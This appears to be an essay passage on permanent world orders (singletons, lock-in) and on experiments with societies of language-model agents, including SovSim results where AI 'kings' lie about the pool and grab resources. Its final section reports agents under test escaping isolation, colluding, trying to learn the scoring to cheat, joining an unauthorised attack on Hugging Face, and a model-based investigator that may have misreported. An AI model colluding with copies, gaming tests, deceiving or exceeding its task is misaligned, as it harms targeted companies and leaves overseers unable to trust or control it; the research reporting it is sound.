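If a single permanent order had a one-in-a-million risk of ending each year, its chance of lasting ten million years would be about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of lasting even a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 100 million. No human institution has lasted long enough to show that a risk this low is possible.

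But the risk doesn't have to stay constant. An institution might begin with a yearly risk of one in a thousand and halve it every century as it improves its machines. The yearly risks would then add up to a finite total, giving it an 87% chance of never failing. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could become stable gradually, without having all the necessary technology at the start. However, better engineering reduces only some risks, such as those to a data centre, and doesn't make powerful aliens less likely to arrive.

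Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) gives a reason to doubt that a singleton could prevent every threat to itself, as Bostrom's definition requires: some threats might destroy it whatever it did. For example, usable energy will eventually run out. That makes literal permanence impossible, but it wouldn't help people living under a tyranny that lasted a billion years.

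### What a permanent order could cost

Bostrom himself warns that creating a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. Anyone who seized the machines could use the same methods to make their own rule permanent.

The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states face a trade-off that a world government would escape. If they let in foreign ideas, their people learn that life is better elsewhere, but if they shut those ideas out, they stagnate and fall behind. He thinks Soviet leaders lost faith partly because they saw that other countries were richer and happier.

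Even a well-meaning singleton could decay. In his blog post *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson argues that large, old systems tend to become rigid and hard to repair, and that competition replaces them. A world government would have no competitors to replace it. Machines that restore themselves to their original state might avoid this decay, but they would also preserve any mistakes in that state.

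Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep many different societies inside it, so that people could still compare them and learn from failures. A minimal singleton might only ban attacks, limit runaway growth and protect each person's right to leave. Its founders and everyone who came after them would have to resist giving it more to do.

Lock-in could also happen in a world with many powers. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of independent groups that send colonists in different directions until no one can coordinate them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that decisions made this century could shape the future for an extremely long time, through AGI-run institutions, much longer lives and the design of later generations. Space settlement could have a similar effect if star systems turn out to be easy to defend. Whoever reaches one first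 might then keep it indefinitely, with no singleton to force them to share it or treat their people well.

Founders might be able to lock in a way of making decisions instead of the decisions themselves. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. The machines would count the votes and protect the voters for millions of years without deciding what anyone should vote for. But a frightened majority could vote to abolish voting unless the founders had forbidden it, in which case they would have locked in at least that rule. A reasonable compromise might be to forbid only changes that would stop later voters from changing their minds, though people would again have to trust the machines to recognise such changes.

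Whether a singleton is worth the risk depends on how likely it is to be good. Suppose a good permanent order is worth 100, a bad one is worth −100, and a world with many powers is worth 40. Creating a singleton is better only if it has more than a 70% chance of being good. If the chance today is 60%, a singleton created now is worth only 20 on average. Suppose waiting a century would raise that chance to 80%, and the world has a 90% chance of lasting that long, with nothing gained or lost if it doesn't. Waiting and then creating a singleton is then worth about 54 on average.

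If the ruthless society grows only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than its neighbour, it will be only about 10% larger after a century, so the growth race is a poor reason to hurry into a permanent order. But if the competitors are uploads that can double their numbers in days, a century is far too long to wait, and people would need at least a temporary limit on copying before they had agreed on anything permanent.

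## What experiments with societies of AI agents show

Nobody has lived under machine administrators, so most arguments about them rely on novels, formulas and the history of human states. Since 2024, researchers have also put language models into small artificial societies to see how the models share resources and treat each other.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, a simulation called GovSim in which five agents, all running on the same model, share a resource such as the fish in a lake. Each month, the agents decide how much to take. What they leave grows back, but if they take too much, the stock collapses. Only the most powerful models ever kept the stock from collapsing before the end of the simulation, and the best of them did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Communication between the agents was essential to sustaining the resource.

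Some of these failures may have come from poor foresight. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes one remedy, telling each agent as it decides how much to take that the stock will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. An agent that needs this reminder may be short-sighted without being especially greedy.

GovSim's agents could overfish but couldn't rob each other. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gave agents food and land and let them farm, trade or fight over each other's goods, with survival as their main aim. The agents fought at first, but later accepted one of their number as ruler and then lived in peace. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people would do much the same. Language models learn from text that includes centuries of discussion of Hobbes, so the agents may have been imitating his account.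 Even if a ruler stops subjects from robbing each other, there is also a risk that the ruler may rob them.

### Equals, bosses and kings

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what agents do once one of them has power over the rest. In its simulation, SovSim, four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120. In each round, an agent can normally take up to $30, in steps of $3. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, so the agents can take a total of $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 is left, the pool is gone for good. The agents know that the game ends after 12 rounds.

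An agent's payoff in each round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left. If all four take $15, each earns $5 + $15 = $20. Taking one more dollar earns an agent a third of a dollar and costs it a quarter of a dollar, so an agent that thought only about the current round would take as much as possible.

But once the agents have taken $60, each further dollar they take shrinks the next pool by two dollars. Even if all four planned to empty that pool, each would gain 1/12 in payoff now but lose half a dollar from its next share, worth 1/6. A selfish agent that looks one round ahead therefore has reason to stop, so sharing among equals is a fairly easy test.

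Borah compared four versions of the game. In the first, four equals choose at the same time. In the second, three workers choose, then a boss who has seen their choices takes up to $30. In the third, a king also moves last, after three peasants, but may take everything they left. In the fourth, the king first tells the peasants how large the pool is, and may lie.

Eleven models from six companies played each version five times. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds.

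| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
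| All models, out of 55 | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

On average, a model's survival was 34.5% lower with a boss than among equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who could lie.

### Why the kingdoms collapsed

Even a selfish king has good reason to hold back. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes it all earns $28 but destroys the pool, while a king who takes $24 earns $8 + $15 = $23 and the pool is full again next round. If the peasants never change their behaviour, a king who takes $24 for 11 rounds and everything in the 12th and last earns $281. Olson's theory predicts this restraint from a stationary bandit.

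GPT-4o's kings came close to it, typically taking $15 to $20 a round until the last, when they took about $75. One wrote in its final round that it no longer needed to think about sustainability. In one run, the king took nothing in the first round to show the peasants that it meant to preserve the pool. The peasants took a moderate $12 each.

GPT-4o-mini agents acting as king considered only the current round. One calculated that taking $72 of the remaining $78 would earn it $25.50, and took the $72. That left $6, so the pool collapsed. Yet in a separate test of six models, including GPT-4o-mini, each model correctly identified at least 92% of the time that taking moderate amounts earns more over many rounds. The GPT-4o-mini kings evidently didn't apply a principle that the model could identify.

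GPT-5's kingdoms failed mainly because the peasants expected the king to take too much. As a boss, GPT-5 took about $30 a round, while its workers took only about $9 each. The boss ended up with about $26 a round and each worker with about $19, and the pool stayed full. As a king, GPT-5 took slightly less in the first round, $25.80 on average. But its peasants usually began taking more than their share by the second round, whereas its workers had waited until the last round. Several peasants reasoned that the king could take whatever they left, so they might as well take it first.

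The king's power to take everything therefore did damage even when the king didn't use it. A promise of moderation might not have helped, because the king could have broken it. With the $30 limit, the boss's workers didn't have to rely on a promise. In the six models that Borah studied most closely, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king.

Kings who could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of the 115 rounds that Borah checked. Most understated it, which gave the peasants a reason to take less. However, the instructions told the king that the announcement didn't have to be true, which may have encouraged the model to lie. Kings who could lie took a larger share of the pool, but it lasted only 0.7 rounds less on average than it did with kings who couldn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

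The words "king" and "peasant" might have led the models to imitate tyrants from literature, so Borah repeated the king version with two models, using neutral names such as "Agent D". GPT-4o still survived all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed within about one round every time. The labels therefore probably don't explain those two models' results, but GPT-5's peasants might have been less suspicious of an "Agent D".

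Another test varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. GPT-4o-mini's kingdoms collapsed at every temperature. GPT-4o's survived in five out of five runs at the two lowest temperatures and four out of five at the two highest. The main experiment used a temperature of zero, at which a model nearly always gives the same response to the same prompt. All five of Gemini-3.1-Flash's runs with a king produced the same total payoff, for example, so they may provide little more evidence than a single run.

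### The same game with people

SovSim copies an experiment from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). Elinor Ostrom had won a Nobel prize for her work on how communities manage shared resources without a ruler. She and her colleagues put 280 people into groups of four, and each group played one version of the game once. A group earned $120 if nobody took anything and $40 if everyone took as much as they could.

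Groups of equals earned far more than the minimum. Groups with a boss did slightly worse, but the difference in how much they left in the pool was small enough that it could be due to chance. Kings did much more harm, taking about $48 on average after the peasants had taken about $17 each, which works out to group earnings of about $55.

Borah concludes that GPT-4o behaved most like people, because its kings took $17.40 in the first round and human kings took $18.16. But the human figure seems to be the amount kings took beyond the $30 that any other player could have taken, which is how Cox and colleagues plotted it. If so, human kings took about $48 in total, and GPT-4o's kings were much more restrained in the first round. GPT-4o's kings also had 11 more rounds to consider, while the human kings had none. GPT-4o's last round is therefore a fairer comparison, and its kings took about $75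 in that round.

Cox and colleagues also ran a second set of games with the same possible payoffs, in which each person began with $10 of their own. Any money they put into a group fund tripled in value, and the king could take from the fund. Peasants put in about as much as peasants in the first games had left in the common pool, but kings took only $0.63 on average. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity, since people who give away their own money seem generous, whereas people who take from a common pool seem selfish, even if they leave the king with just as much.

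This could matter if a few humans controlled the machines in a society of abundance. The machines would produce nearly everything, so most people would have contributed little that a ruler might feel obliged to respect, and the ruler might treat the whole economy as a common pool. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, since it involved small sums and strangers who would never knowingly meet again.

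### From small games to real administrators

SovSim's kings had one number to consider and three subjects who couldn't talk to each other, punish anyone or choose another king. A few lines of instructions gave the kings their role. Real machine administrators would have much more training, and their makers would presumably try to give them some concern for the people they governed. Those people would also be very different from the ruler, whereas SovSim's subjects were copies of the king.

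The models are also old by the field's standards. GPT-4o came out in 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and both have much more capable successors. A better model would probably not repeat GPT-4o-mini's mistake of destroying the pool for one good round. But greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily have helped GPT-5's peasants, because it can be rational to distrust a ruler with unlimited power.

The known final round makes this distrust worse, because expecting a grab in round 12 can lead players to expect one in round 11, and so on back to the start, as in the raiding game between North and South. One of o4-mini's peasants used this argument to justify taking the full $30. Real administrators would seldom know exactly when their rule would end, which should make restraint easier. An exception is an administrator that knows when its owners plan to replace it. GPT-4o's kings, the most reliable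 in the experiment, changed their behaviour as soon as no later rounds remained.

SovSim also provides little evidence about a ruler that could earn more by clearing people off their land, because its kings lose income if they destroy the pool.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. Models trained to reason at length before answering were less likely to pay to punish others and more likely to live off others' contributions. As a result, both they and their groups earned less.

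Careful reasoning can easily lead a selfish agent to this choice. Suppose an agent loses 1 by punishing a free rider, and the better behaviour that follows is worth 0.5 to each of ten agents, including the punisher. The group gains 5 from a loss of 1, but no selfish agent will punish, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.5. The Minds in Banks's novels keep each other in order partly because they are willing to go to some trouble to do it, and making machines cleverer wouldn't by itself make them willing.

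Researchers have since begun to study more complex institutions. Ryan Faulkner and colleagues examined elected leaders in an April 2026 paper. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents in GovSim can govern themselves through rules that run as code.

### Copies that helped each other break the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

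Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They tried to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. According to the investigators, agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

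About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of a single research model. Having several machines check each other may be no safer than relying on a single planner if the machines are copies that share a weakness.

The incident doesn't directly test such a plan, because nobody had asked these agents to guard against each other's misconduct, and their training may have encouraged them to collaborate. Copies with clear instructions to report wrongdoing might have behaved better. The agents were nearly identical but didn't all make the same choice. At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, though its refusal didn't stop the others.

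The investigators at Redwood Research and METR had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model whose copies had made up about 5% of the attackers. It made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators didn't catch it lying about those agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.
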